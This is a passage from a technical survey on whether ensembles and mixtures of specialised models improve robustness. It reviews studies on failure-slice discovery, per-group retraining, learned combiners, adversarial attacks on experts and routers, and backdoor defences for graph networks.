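A set of algorithms might do better than one simply because it offers more answers to choose from. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, provide a comparison that helps separate this from specialisation. Their method also has a language model write algorithms, but it judges the set as a whole:

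score of set H = average over problems of (the smallest shortfall of any algorithm in H).

An algorithm with a poor average can therefore be included in the set if it solves a few problems that the others handle badly. Liu and colleagues compared their set with the ten best algorithms from FunSearch, which selects for average performance. One task was to pack items, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. The table shows the excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins when each problem is solved with the best algorithm for it in each set.

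| Test problems | FunSearch's best algorithm | FunSearch's best ten | EoH-S set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, bin capacity 200 | 2.13% | 2.00% | 1.13% |
| 1,000 items, bin capacity 500 | 1.24% | 1.24% | 1.24% |
| 5,000 items, bin capacity 200 | 1.59% | 1.53% | 0.33% |
| 10,000 items, bin capacity 200 | 1.52% | 1.23% | 0.14% |

Adding FunSearch's nine next-best algorithms helped little, while the complementary set did much better in three of the four rows. The training problems had a bin capacity of 100 and at most 2,000 items, so the advantage held under a moderate shift. But each row covers only five problems, and a single algorithm that did well on all five could explain some of the gain.

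Small test sets can make a single algorithm look better than it is. According to *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025), an algorithm written by a language model beat Best Fit, a classic packing rule, on 5 problems, but the two were almost equally good on 94,500 varied problems.

Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026), in *MOSAIC*, repeat the stress test throughout the search, which Robusta does not. Their main example is finding a short route through a set of cities. They divide the possible problems into a grid by features such as how the distances are distributed, and each occupied cell has its own specialist. Each round works as follows:

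1. Pick pairs of algorithms that do well in distant parts of the grid.
2. Have a language model write a program that generates problems on which one algorithm in a pair does much better than the other, and then the reverse.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts from a problem's features which algorithm wins.
4. Add the new problems to the grid and update the specialists in those cells.
5. Write new algorithms by combining or changing existing ones. A new algorithm replaces a cell's specialist only if it does better on that cell's problems.

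Gungordu and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. The full method produced routes that were on average 9.57% longer than the best known. Keeping the initial problems fixed raised this to 10.24%, so repeated testing helped modestly. Replacing the grid with one population, selected for average performance, raised it to 13.12%. That change also removed the stored notes on what works in each region, so the loss of specialists may not explain the whole increase.

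In all these experiments, a system can run every member and keep the best answer, because it can measure how much traffic a routing carries or how long a route is. A classifier usually can't check its answers this way, so it needs a router or a vote. These results therefore support training specialists for failure regions, but they don't show whether a classifier could choose among them.

### Finding failure groups in classifiers

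Step 2 is also harder for classifiers. MetaOpt can search for failures because the best routing has an exact mathematical description, but nobody has such a description of what makes a photograph show a cow. Researchers instead look for patterns in a classifier's mistakes on labelled images. They call a failure region an "error slice" and the search for such regions "slice discovery".

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines the target for medical images. Let e(S) be the error rate on a set of images S. An attribute, such as the angle of an X-ray, marks a failure group if

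e(images of a class with the attribute) ≫ e(images of the same class without it).

A system that trains a member for each group also needs a rule for images that belong to more than one.

The search for failures needs held-out images. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that modern networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few mistakes to study there. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches, one of which groups the mistakes and then describes each group. Domino (2022) does this with CLIP, which represents images and captions as points in the same space. Domino finds clusters of mistakes among these points and matches them with descriptions. Spotlight looks for areas with many failures in the classifier's internal representation. FACTS first trains the classifier to rely more heavily on misleading cues, to make the resulting failures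 stand out.

The other approach is to tag images with attributes, such as "night" or "snow", and then look for tags with high error rates. Large models that process both images and text have made this tagging much easier.

Either approach can find groups whose high error rates are due only to chance. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of images everywhere, and an engineer checks 100 groups of 20 images each. About four groups will have an error rate of 25% or more by luck. A specialist for one of these would have no particular weakness to fix, so the engineer should confirm each group on fresh images before training a member for it.

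The data can also contain too few examples of a failure to reveal it. *GH-ESD* (2025) says that the coverage and bias of the evaluation data inherently limit which failures can be found, and suggests combining automated searches with human knowledge.

Researchers also have to decide how finely to divide a real group of failures. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours small groups in which the failures are alike. For example, it might separate young blond men from blond men with rosy cheeks instead of grouping them together. Narrow groups make the cause of a failure clearer, but they leave fewer examples for training each specialist and give the router more groups to distinguish.

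### Training a member for each group

Most recent work on failure groups stops at finding and describing them, and few studies from 2025 or 2026 train a separate classifier for each. The closest match is slightly older. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, find a classifier's failure groups and then retrain a separate output head for each suspected cause:

1. For one class, calculate the average difference between the internal representations of correctly and incorrectly classified images.
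2. Find the captions or medical reports that best match this difference, and have a language model suggest which attributes the classifier relies on.
3. Test each suggestion by comparing accuracy on images with and without the attribute.
4. For each confirmed attribute, retrain a head on held-out images that are balanced between those with the attribute and those without.
5. For a new image, use the head whose attribute matches the image most closely.

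On chest X-rays, the method identified chest tubes as a misleading cue. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. The classifier detected the condition in about 98% of patients with a tube but only 31% of those without, who are more likely to need a diagnosis.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, LADDER and DFR. DFR retrains a single head on balanced data but requires group labels.

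| Images | Ordinary training | DFR, one head | LADDER, several heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA portraits | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Mammograms (RSNA) | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Mammograms (VinDr) | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

LADDER did better on all five datasets, and by 14 points on one of them. This is weaker evidence for specialisation than it seems, because the two methods used different groups as well as different numbers of heads. A cleaner test would train one head on all the groups that LADDER found. Each head also trains on images both with and without an attribute, so it is closer to a generalist with one bias corrected than to a full specialist.

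*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares separate members with a pooled one for language-model agents instead of classifiers. When the agent fails a task, it reviews its attempt and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do differently. It uses these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights about 0.02% of the model's size. A router compares the description of a new task with those of earlier failures and can reload the adapter from the most similar one.

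The agent initially solved 64 of 165 research tasks in the GAIA benchmark, and the loop recovered 28 of the 101 failures (27.7%). A single pooled adapter, trained on the lessons from all the failures, recovered 16.7%, and a larger pooled adapter recovered 14.6%. Giving each task the adapter from the least similar failure recovered only 9.6%. But 7 of the 28 recoveries came from a final attempt without any adapter. Excluding them lowers the loop's rate to 20.8%, so its lead over a pooled adapter is smaller if the pooled runs had no such extra attempt.

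The adapters' strengths were fairly stable. Across three benchmarks, when the agent solved a task with this method at the next encounter, it also solved it at the following two encounters 67% of the time, compared with 43% when the base model simply retried. Most of these tests repeated the task that produced the adapter, though, so they don't show that an adapter covers a wider failure region.

In a separate test, Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on failures from GAIA's easiest level and used them on 86 harder tasks. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while giving the base model a second attempt raised it only to 43%. What the adapters learned therefore transferred to some extent, although the gain amounts to nine tasks.

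The agent uses an adapter only after learning that its first attempt has failed. In these experiments, the benchmark's grader supplied that information. A deployed agent would need a user's complaint or a reliable check of its own work, and a classifier would need some other sign that its first label was wrong.

### One specialist for each kind of variation

A designer who already knows how inputs are likely to vary can skip the search for failures. *EnsAug* (De, Irani and Metsis, 2026) takes this approach with models that recognise sign language and other movements from the positions of a person's joints. Each member trains on the original data plus copies altered by one kind of data augmentation, such as a different camera angle, larger hands or a faster movement. The members then vote, so there is no router.

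The ensemble beat both a single generalist trained on a mixture of the alterations and an ensemble whose members trained on random samples of the unaltered data. With eight members, it recognised 92.7% of signs in SIGNUM, a set of German signs, while a single member averaged 89.7%. Five members reached 92.0%. None of the people in the test recordings appeared in the training data.

The comparison leaves out an ensemble of generalists, each trained on all the alterations. Such an ensemble would also benefit from voting, so the experiment doesn't show that giving each member a different alteration is better than giving every member all of them. De and colleagues suggest that learning several alterations at once may pull one network's weights in conflicting directions, but they didn't measure this.

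The choice of alterations matters. The researchers also trained one member for each of six generic alterations, such as random noise, and had them vote. On WLASL-100, a set of 100 American signs, that ensemble scored 66.3%, the same as its best member. The version with alterations based on the human body scored 72.8%.

There is also little evidence that the members specialised. When at least one of two members got a SIGNUM sign wrong, both did 37% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, two members with 89.7% accuracy would both be wrong on only about 5% of such signs. The remaining differences between members could help a vote, but they could come from the random seed as well as the alterations. A direct test would check whether the member trained on rotated views does better than the others on new recordings from unusual angles.

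### Failures the combiner never saw

The part that combines an ensemble's members can fail even if each member works well. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) report this in *Fusion Under Component Failure* for their own system for detecting AI-generated images. Its three detectors produce five scores between 0 (real) and 1 (generated), and a combiner made of boosted decision trees turns these into one probability. The team had fitted the combiner on a separate collection of images.

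On 2,000 pictures of faces, the combined system was right 94.7% of the time, the same as its best single score. Refitting the combiner on the same kind of faces raised this to 98.1%, compared with 96.6% for the best score after a similar adjustment. On 80 screenshots, neither the original system nor any single score was distinguishable from guessing. The face results may overstate the detectors' ability, because compression settings alone were enough to tell the real pictures from the generated ones.

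The most serious problem appeared when detectors failed to return a score. This never happened on the 2,080 test images, so Singh and colleagues made 14 unusual or damaged files to test this. For a single-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The fifth was 0.019, meaning the image was almost certainly real, but the combiner gave a 99.85% probability that it was generated. For an image 4,096 pixels wide and 3 high, the only two scores returned both indicated a real image, but the combiner gave a 99.91% probability that it was generated.

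The combiner's decision trees could accept a missing score by sending it down a default branch, but no training example had shown which branch was right. When all five scores were missing, the trees gave a 99.95% probability that the image was generated.

Training a combiner with some scores missing helps it handle the kinds of fault included in the training. When the researchers randomly removed half the scores, a combiner fitted on complete scores was right 73.3% of the time, and one fitted with scores missing in the same way was right 90.8% of the time. But random removal did not reproduce the actual faults, in which three of the five scores disappeared together because they came from versions of one detector that prepared images in the same way. Like Knight and Leveson's programs, these versions shared a weakness. Singh and colleagues conclude that a learned combiner covers only the faults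 in its training data, and that its answer to a new fault is arbitrary.

They suggest a fixed rule outside the combiner instead. The system gives no answer unless at least two detectors with different designs return a score, and it averages whatever scores it has. This rule would have rejected the single-pixel image and given the narrow image a 25% probability of being generated. It is less suitable for specialists, because two members may return scores when only one of them is competent on the input. For a system built by the stress-test loop, the base model is a more natural fallback, if the router can detect when a specialist has failed.

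## How specialised members fare under deliberate attack

Singh and colleagues' combiner failed on files with damage that could occur by accident. An attacker searches for such failures deliberately, so a weak member can do more harm. Under distribution shift, a member that is poor at night photographs does harm only when a night photograph arrives and the router sends it to that member. An attacker can start from any photograph and choose the most harmful permitted alteration. If the system has a router, the attacker can try to make the selected member wrong or make the router select a member that is weak on that input. In the two-region example, manipulating the routing alone could raise the failure rate from 2% to 30%.

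A simple identity shows what this means for specialisation. Call an input safe with a member if the member answers it correctly under every permitted alteration. For two members A and B,

share safe with at least one + share safe with both = A's robust accuracy + B's robust accuracy.

A router that always finds a safe member, when there is one, is right on at least the share of inputs where one or both members are robust. If the attacker can send any input to either member and then fool that member, the ensemble is right only on the share where both are robust. The table shows both cases for two members that each have a robust accuracy of 60%.

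| Inputs safe with both members | Ideal router | Router under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 45% | 75% | 45% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% |

If the members' own accuracies stay the same, specialisation lowers accuracy with a hostile router by as much as it raises accuracy with an ideal one. Accuracy with a real router will usually fall between the two, because an alteration that redirects an input may not also cause an error in the member that receives it.

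Testers count only the failures they find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak test overstates robustness. The most demanding tests assume an attacker who knows the whole system, including every member's weights. Milder tests use images that were altered to fool a different network and may not fool the ensemble.

### Specialists that have to agree

An early defence used specialists to detect attacks, so that the system could withhold an answer. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that when an attacker alters images of one class, a network misclassifies most of them into only a few other classes. They altered 5,000 training images and counted the wrong labels a network gave to each class.

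For a problem with ten classes, the ensemble has 20 specialists, two for each class, and one generalist trained on all ten. In the pair for cats, for example, one specialist covers the classes that account for at least 80% of the mistakes on altered images of cats, and the other covers the remaining classes. Each specialist trains only on images of the classes it covers.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had used their generalist's top prediction to choose the specialists. Abbasi and Gagné could not do this, because attacks usually fool the generalist. They used a vote:

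1. All 21 members label the image.
2. If one class gets every vote it could possibly get, the system averages the predictions of the members that voted for it.
3. Otherwise, the system averages the predictions of all 21 members.
4. If the highest probability in the average is below a threshold, such as 50%, the system rejects the image.

Each class belongs to exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs, so it can get at most 11 votes, ten from specialists and one from the generalist. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the 11 members that cover cats should all predict "cat". The other ten don't have that label, and the system ignores their votes.

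Suppose an attacker alters the photograph so that the generalist answers "dog". The system confidently accepts this label only if all ten specialists that cover dogs also answer "dog". If any of them disagrees, the system averages all 21 members. "Dog" then has at most 10 of the 21 votes, which gives it a probability of about 48% if the other members assign it almost no probability, so the system rejects the photograph.

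Abbasi and Gagné tested an ensemble of specialists on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs that they had altered to fool a separate network. The ensemble assigned low confidence to most of the images it misclassified, and it separated them from ordinary images better than an ensemble of five generalists did. It was also less confident about some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so it would reject more of those too.

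### An attacker who knows the design

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the same design against an attacker with full knowledge of it. For each digit, the attacker picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the generalist and every specialist covering that class vote for it. They all did so on every digit tested, so the system accepted each wrong label with the highest possible confidence.

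The specialists did make the attack harder, as fooling them took alterations that were on average 81.2% larger than those needed to fool a single network. If the attacker spread the alterations evenly over the 784 pixels of an image, each pixel would change by about 9% of the range from black to white, compared with 5% for a single network. He et al. still consider this small.

For 33 of the digits, the randomly chosen target class was one that attacks often turn the true class into. Abbasi and Gagné had designed the specialists around these common mistakes, but the mistakes were easier than average to cause, requiring changes equivalent to about 7% per pixel. The test by He and colleagues did not cover CIFAR-10, where the members were too inaccurate for the system to be confident even about ordinary photographs.

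In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues returned to the design and tested it against attackers with full knowledge. The table shows how often an altered image got a wrong label without being rejected. In the rows for full knowledge, the attacker refined each alteration in ten steps.

| Images | What the attacker knows | One network | Five generalists | Specialists and generalist |
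|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | A separate network | 48.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| Digits | The whole system | 66.8% | 48.6% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | A separate network | 59.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | The whole system | 93.9% | 45.8% | 34.2% |

The specialists did best in every row, but their ensemble had up to 21 members and the generalist ensemble had five, so some of the advantage could come from having more votes. On CIFAR-10, the specialists ensemble also wrongly rejected or mislabelled 21% of ordinary images, compared with 18.5% for the five generalists and 12% for the single network.

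A larger problem is that these attacks were quick and simple, and He and colleagues had warned that such attacks can fail where a more thorough search succeeds. Abbasi and colleagues tried a stronger attack, but they aimed it at a second ensemble of specialists with the same design. They tested the first ensemble on the resulting 100 digits, and it rejected 74%. Some of the other 26% were so distorted that a person might misread them.

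This result suggests that knowing the design helps an attacker much less than knowing the weights. It does not rebut the finding of He and colleagues, whose attacker had the weights and succeeded every time.

### Weaknesses that members share

The attacker could win unanimous votes because a single alteration can fool many members at once. Warren He and colleagues measured this overlap for three detectors that different teams had built to recognise altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Photographs altered to evade one of the first two detectors also evaded the third more than 90% of the time. Photographs altered to evade the third evaded each of the others about 20% of the time. Fooling the classifier while evading all three detectors took alterations 60% larger than fooling the classifier alone. As with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, separate development did not make the failures independent.

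Another option is to train members to have different weaknesses, so that an alteration that fools one is less likely to fool the others. DVERGE, a method from 2020, does this. An earlier method by Kariyappa and Qureshi has a similar aim, but Abbasi and colleagues consider it slow to train because it compares every pair of members on every training image.

A majority vote can be much more robust when alterations that fool one member rarely fool the others. Suppose three members choose between two classes, and an attacker alters an image so that it fools one of them. If the alteration also fools each of the others 90% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 99% of the time. If it fools each of them only 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 36% of the time.

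This calculation assumes that the attacker has a copy of only one member. An attacker who has all three can look for an alteration that fools any two, so the members' different weaknesses may protect the ensemble much less. An ensemble that resists images altered to fool another model may therefore still fail against an attacker who knows all its members.

### Attacking the experts and attacking the router

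In 2022, Puigcerver and colleagues reported that mixtures of experts could be more robust than ordinary networks that needed similar computation. Their explanation, as summarised in *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025), is that sending different inputs to different experts can make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input.

That advantage may disappear under adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs altered to fool it. The 2023 study that introduced AdvMoE found that mixture-of-experts networks and ordinary networks behaved similarly under this training, although the mixtures had more capacity. AdvMoE alternates between training the router and training the experts to resist attacks.

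In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained mixtures of four experts on ordinary images, then attacked the whole model, the experts alone or the router alone. They used PGD, a common attack, and AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Images | Test | No attack | Whole model | Experts only | Router only |
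|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 92.1% | 14.3% | 3.0% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 82.1% | 34.5% | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 82.1% | 14.2% | 26.1% | 59.0% |

The experts were much easier to attack than the router. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the experts being more complex than the router, which was a single layer. Another reason may be that nothing required these experts to specialise. If all four learn much the same thing, sending an image to a different one does little harm.

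The first row also shows that a weak test can overstate robustness. The PGD attack on the whole model left 52.5% accuracy, while the alterations aimed at the experts left 3.1%. An attacker who targets the whole model can use those same alterations, so the model's true robust accuracy was at most about 3%.

Ordinary adversarial training did not fix the weak experts. It mainly strengthens the expert that the router selects, but altering the image can make the router select another one. During one training run, accuracy under attack suddenly fell by more than 10 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to such switches. They added a second term to the training loss that keeps the output of the router's second choice similar on original and altered images.

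On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 53.7% to 69.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 54.4%. AdvMoE, retrained for comparison, scored 58.7% under PGD and 44.2% under AutoAttack.

### Why one weak expert matters

Zhang and colleagues also derive an alteration size below which an attack cannot change a mixture's answer. Let aᵢ be the weight the router gives expert i, and let rᵢ be the fastest rate at which an alteration can change that weight. Let Lᵢ be the fastest rate at which it can change the expert's score for any class, with scores between 0 and 1. If the mixture's score for the right class exceeds every other score by at least m, a simplified version of their result is

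safe size = m / Σ (2rᵢ + 2aᵢLᵢ).

The factor of 2 is there because an attack can lower the right class's score and raise a wrong one's at the same time. Suppose m is 0.6 and two experts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If every r is 1 and every L is 2, the sum is 8 and the safe size is 0.075. If the second expert is ten times as sensitive, with an L of 20, the sum rises to 11.6 and the safe size falls by almost a third, to 0.052, even though that expert has only a tenth of the weight.

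The formula's guarantee holds only when the weights change gradually. It does not cover the main experiments, which used a router that picks a single expert, because a tiny alteration can make an expert's weight jump from 0 to 1. After such a jump, an expert that had no influence before the attack determines the entire answer.

Zhang and colleagues then blended their robust mixture with an ordinary one to recover accuracy on unaltered images. With 70% of the weight on the robust mixture, the blend correctly classified 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 33.6% of images when AutoAttack targeted the whole blend. When AutoAttack targeted only the ordinary mixture, accuracy fell to 14.3%. Training the two mixtures together raised these figures to 92.3%, 54.6% and 45.6%. In both cases, attacking only the weaker mixture did more damage than attacking the whole blend, so the lower figure is the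 better estimate of robustness.

### When a single expert beats the mixture

Pavlitska and colleagues found that a mixture of experts can be less robust than one of its experts. They replaced parts of two standard image classifiers with layers of experts and trained them on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One such layer near the end of the network improved robustness when the network was adversarially trained, but the experts made little difference without that training.

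One of the balancing losses Pavlitska and colleagues tried, the switch loss, failed to prevent collapse, so a few experts received most of the adversarial training. They then turned off the router and sent every image to the same expert. In three of five mixture sizes, some single experts were clearly more accurate under attack than the whole mixture. The best had about 25% accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 percentage points higher than the network without expert layers. On ordinary images, the mixture was more accurate than any of its experts.

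This result is weak evidence for specialisation, because an expert that handles every image well is a generalist. It suggests that the router sent some attacked images to experts with too little training to withstand the attack. Picking the best of up to 32 experts by their test scores also makes the chosen expert look somewhat better than it is.

Mixtures trained with another balancing loss, which kept more experts in use, were more robust than the collapsed ones in nearly all comparisons. Adding experts improved robustness up to about eight, then reduced it. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that each expert then received too few examples to train well.

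### Experts for different kinds of alteration

The experiments so far mostly limited attackers in one way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, consider three limits on the total size of an alteration. On CIFAR-100, where an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, the limits are:

- ℓ∞: no number changes by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the range.
- ℓ1: the changes add up to at most 12, so the attacker could change 12 numbers completely and leave the rest alone.
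- ℓ2: the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most 0.5.

A network trained to withstand one kind of alteration may remain vulnerable to the others, and training it against all three requires compromises. Zhang and Wang instead give each kind its own expert. They build the system as follows:

1. Train one network against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks.
2. Connect the two networks' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, by a curve on which every point is a complete network.
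3. Test networks at evenly spaced points on the curve and discard those that are too weak against any of the three attacks.
4. From the rest, pick the best network for ordinary images and the best for each kind of attack.
5. Find the three layers that matter most under attack, and copy those layers from the four chosen networks to make four experts per layer. All the experts share the remaining layers.
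6. Add a router to each of the three layers, which picks one expert per image, and train the routers and experts together on ordinary and altered images.

The curve in step 2 is

weights at t = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only ω, which determines how the curve bends, so that the networks along it withstand all three kinds of attack as well as possible. Networks near each end remain best at the attack that end trained against, while resistance to ℓ2 attacks peaks at two points in between. The differences are therefore stable enough to select experts by.

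Training the curve is slow. Zhang and Wang prove that updating only some of its parameters does little harm if the others would have changed little anyway. They use the initial gradients to estimate which parameters matter. Updating only the top 30% cut the curve's training time by 36% and lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point on ordinary images and on each attack. Updating a random 30% lowered average accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 16.8% to 12.4%.

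The next table compares the finished system with two single networks under attacks from AutoAttack. MSD trains one network against the strongest of the three attacks on each image, and ERMC selects one network from a curve. The last column counts an image only if the system withstands all three attacks on it.

| Images | System | No attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
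| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 54.7% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ERMC | 55.7% | 17.4% | 35.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | MSD | 69.9% | 62.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | ERMC | 67.2% | 42.2% | 50.7% | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Robust CurveMoE | 73.6% | 67.6% | 54.3% | 42.0% | 39.7% |

The mixture did best in every column. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under all three attacks from 15.86% to 18.23%. But it had more parameters than a single network and an extra round of training. Zhang and Wang don't report a single network with the same advantages, so the gain may not come entirely from specialised experts. Using expert copies of five layers instead of three raised accuracy further, to 19.45%, but copies of seven layers brought no more improvement and took more than twice as long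 to train as copies of three.

### A minimum standard for every expert

Step 3 guards against an attacker who uses one kind of alteration to reach an expert trained for another. For each network on the curve, Zhang and Wang take its lowest accuracy across the three attacks. They keep the network only if this figure is within a set margin of the best such figure on the curve:

lowest accuracy at t ≥ best lowest accuracy on the curve − margin.

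Four hypothetical networks show how this works.

| Network | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 35% | 12% | 12% |
| Q | 26% | 36% | 17% | 17% |
| R | 22% | 37% | 18% | 18% |
| S | 15% | 34% | 21% | 15% |

R's lowest accuracy, 18%, is the best of the four. With a margin of 2 points, only Q and R qualify, and Q becomes the ℓ1 expert. Widening the margin to 10 points lets all four qualify, and P replaces Q. P is better than Q against ℓ1 attacks, but an attacker who can send it an ℓ∞ alteration will succeed more often than against Q.

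Zhang and Wang tested this danger directly. Their attacker stayed within an ℓ∞ limit and tried to make the router choose the ℓ1 expert and to make that expert give a wrong answer. The last column of the table shows the accuracy under this attack.

| Images | Margin | No attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ attack aimed at the ℓ1 expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 points | 58.3% | 28.4% | 36.5% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
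| CIFAR-100 | 5 points | 61.3% | 31.2% | 36.2% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 points | 62.7% | 31.7% | 36.7% | 22.3% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 2 points | 73.6% | 67.6% | 54.3% | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5 points | 73.9% | 68.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 10 points | 73.8% | 69.3% | 54.9% | 47.5% | 15.7% |

Widening the margin admits more specialised experts and improves most of the ordinary scores, but it lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 under the targeted attack from 38.18% to 15.67%. An engineer who ran only the standard tests would therefore choose the widest margin and get the system most vulnerable to this attack.

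The targeted attack also casts doubt on the comparison with single networks. If it used the same ℓ∞ limit as the standard test, and the last column counts the system's final answers, then accuracy under all three attacks cannot exceed the figure in that column. For the recommended margin of 2 points on CIFAR-100, that accuracy would be at most 14.6%, not 18.2%. ERMC scored 15.9% and has no router to attack, so the mixture's lead would disappear. On ImageNet-100, the mixture could keep a lead of at most 0.7 points.

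Even these figures may be too high, because Zhang and Wang report this attack for only one specialist, and attacking another might do more damage. The minimum standard also applies to the complete networks on the curve, before Zhang and Wang combine their layers and retrain them, so the final experts may not meet it.

### Blending all the experts

Zhang and Wang use a router because they expect averaging to dilute the answer of the one expert that can withstand an attack. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) instead have their router give some weight to each of nine experts, so that the system does not depend on any one of them. One expert starts out trained on ordinary images, four on images altered in a single step, and four on images altered in many steps. All nine then train together with the router.

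On CIFAR-10, the blend correctly classified 91.2% of ordinary images and about 64% of images under the strongest PGD tests. Under the same tests, a single adversarially trained network scored 58%. Another mixture, SoE, scored 62%, and AdvMoE scored about 43%.

The test was probably weak, because networks with no defence still classified 37% to 47% of images correctly under it. Zhang and colleagues used the same ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10, and their attack on an undefended mixture's experts reduced accuracy to 3%. Meymani and Razavi-Far's 64% is therefore not comparable with the AutoAttack results for other mixtures, and they did not run AutoAttack on their own.

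They did include a test that they call adaptive, which takes the router into account, but their ordinary PGD tests already did this, and the adaptive version gave nearly the same score. A small change in the test had a much larger effect on AdvMoE. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy fell from 42.7% under 50 steps of PGD to 8.1% under 100 steps with several restarts. The blend's score barely changed between these two tests, which is some evidence in its favour.

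The experiments also don't show whether blending caused the improvement. Meymani and Razavi-Far did not compare it with a router that picks one expert, or with nine networks that all had the same adversarial training. The system runs all nine experts on every image, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of experts.

### Finding the experts an attack has missed

*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025) gives unusually direct evidence on whether a router can use experts' different strengths under attack. It studies mixtures of graph neural networks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds nodes with a hidden pattern to the training graph, and the network then gives the attacker's chosen label to any node connected to that pattern.

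Researchers trained an ordinary mixture of 48 experts on OGB-Arxiv, a graph of scientific papers, and attacked it with a backdoor. About a fifth of the experts were robust, meaning the attack succeeded against them less than 20% of the time. But the router sent these experts less than 20% of the attacked nodes, which is about what they would have received if it had chosen experts at random.

Feng and colleagues changed both the experts and the router. An expert classifies a node using information from the node's neighbours, so they penalised experts for relying on the same neighbours. An attacker who tampers with some neighbours should then cause errors in only some of the experts. Feng and colleagues also retrained the router to treat unusually strong disagreement between experts as a sign of attack. For such nodes, training lowers the router's confidence in the usual answer and steers it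 towards experts that give a different one.

One backdoor attack on OGB-Arxiv succeeded 99.6% of the time against an ordinary graph network but only 0.03% of the time against a model with specialised experts, which was also slightly more accurate on clean nodes. Another backdoor attack still succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the datasets when the model had 12 experts, but almost never when it had 48.

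The defence was less effective against attackers who added or removed links. When they changed 10% of the links in OGB-Arxiv, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 34.5%. The new mixture reached 39.9%, the best result of the methods tested, but recovered only about a sixth of the loss.

The main experiments used existing attacks that were not designed to target this router. Since the router uses disagreement among the experts to recognise an attack, an attacker who knew this could try to make them agree on a wrong label. Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble also relied on disagreement, and He and colleagues defeated it by making its members vote unanimously for a wrong label.
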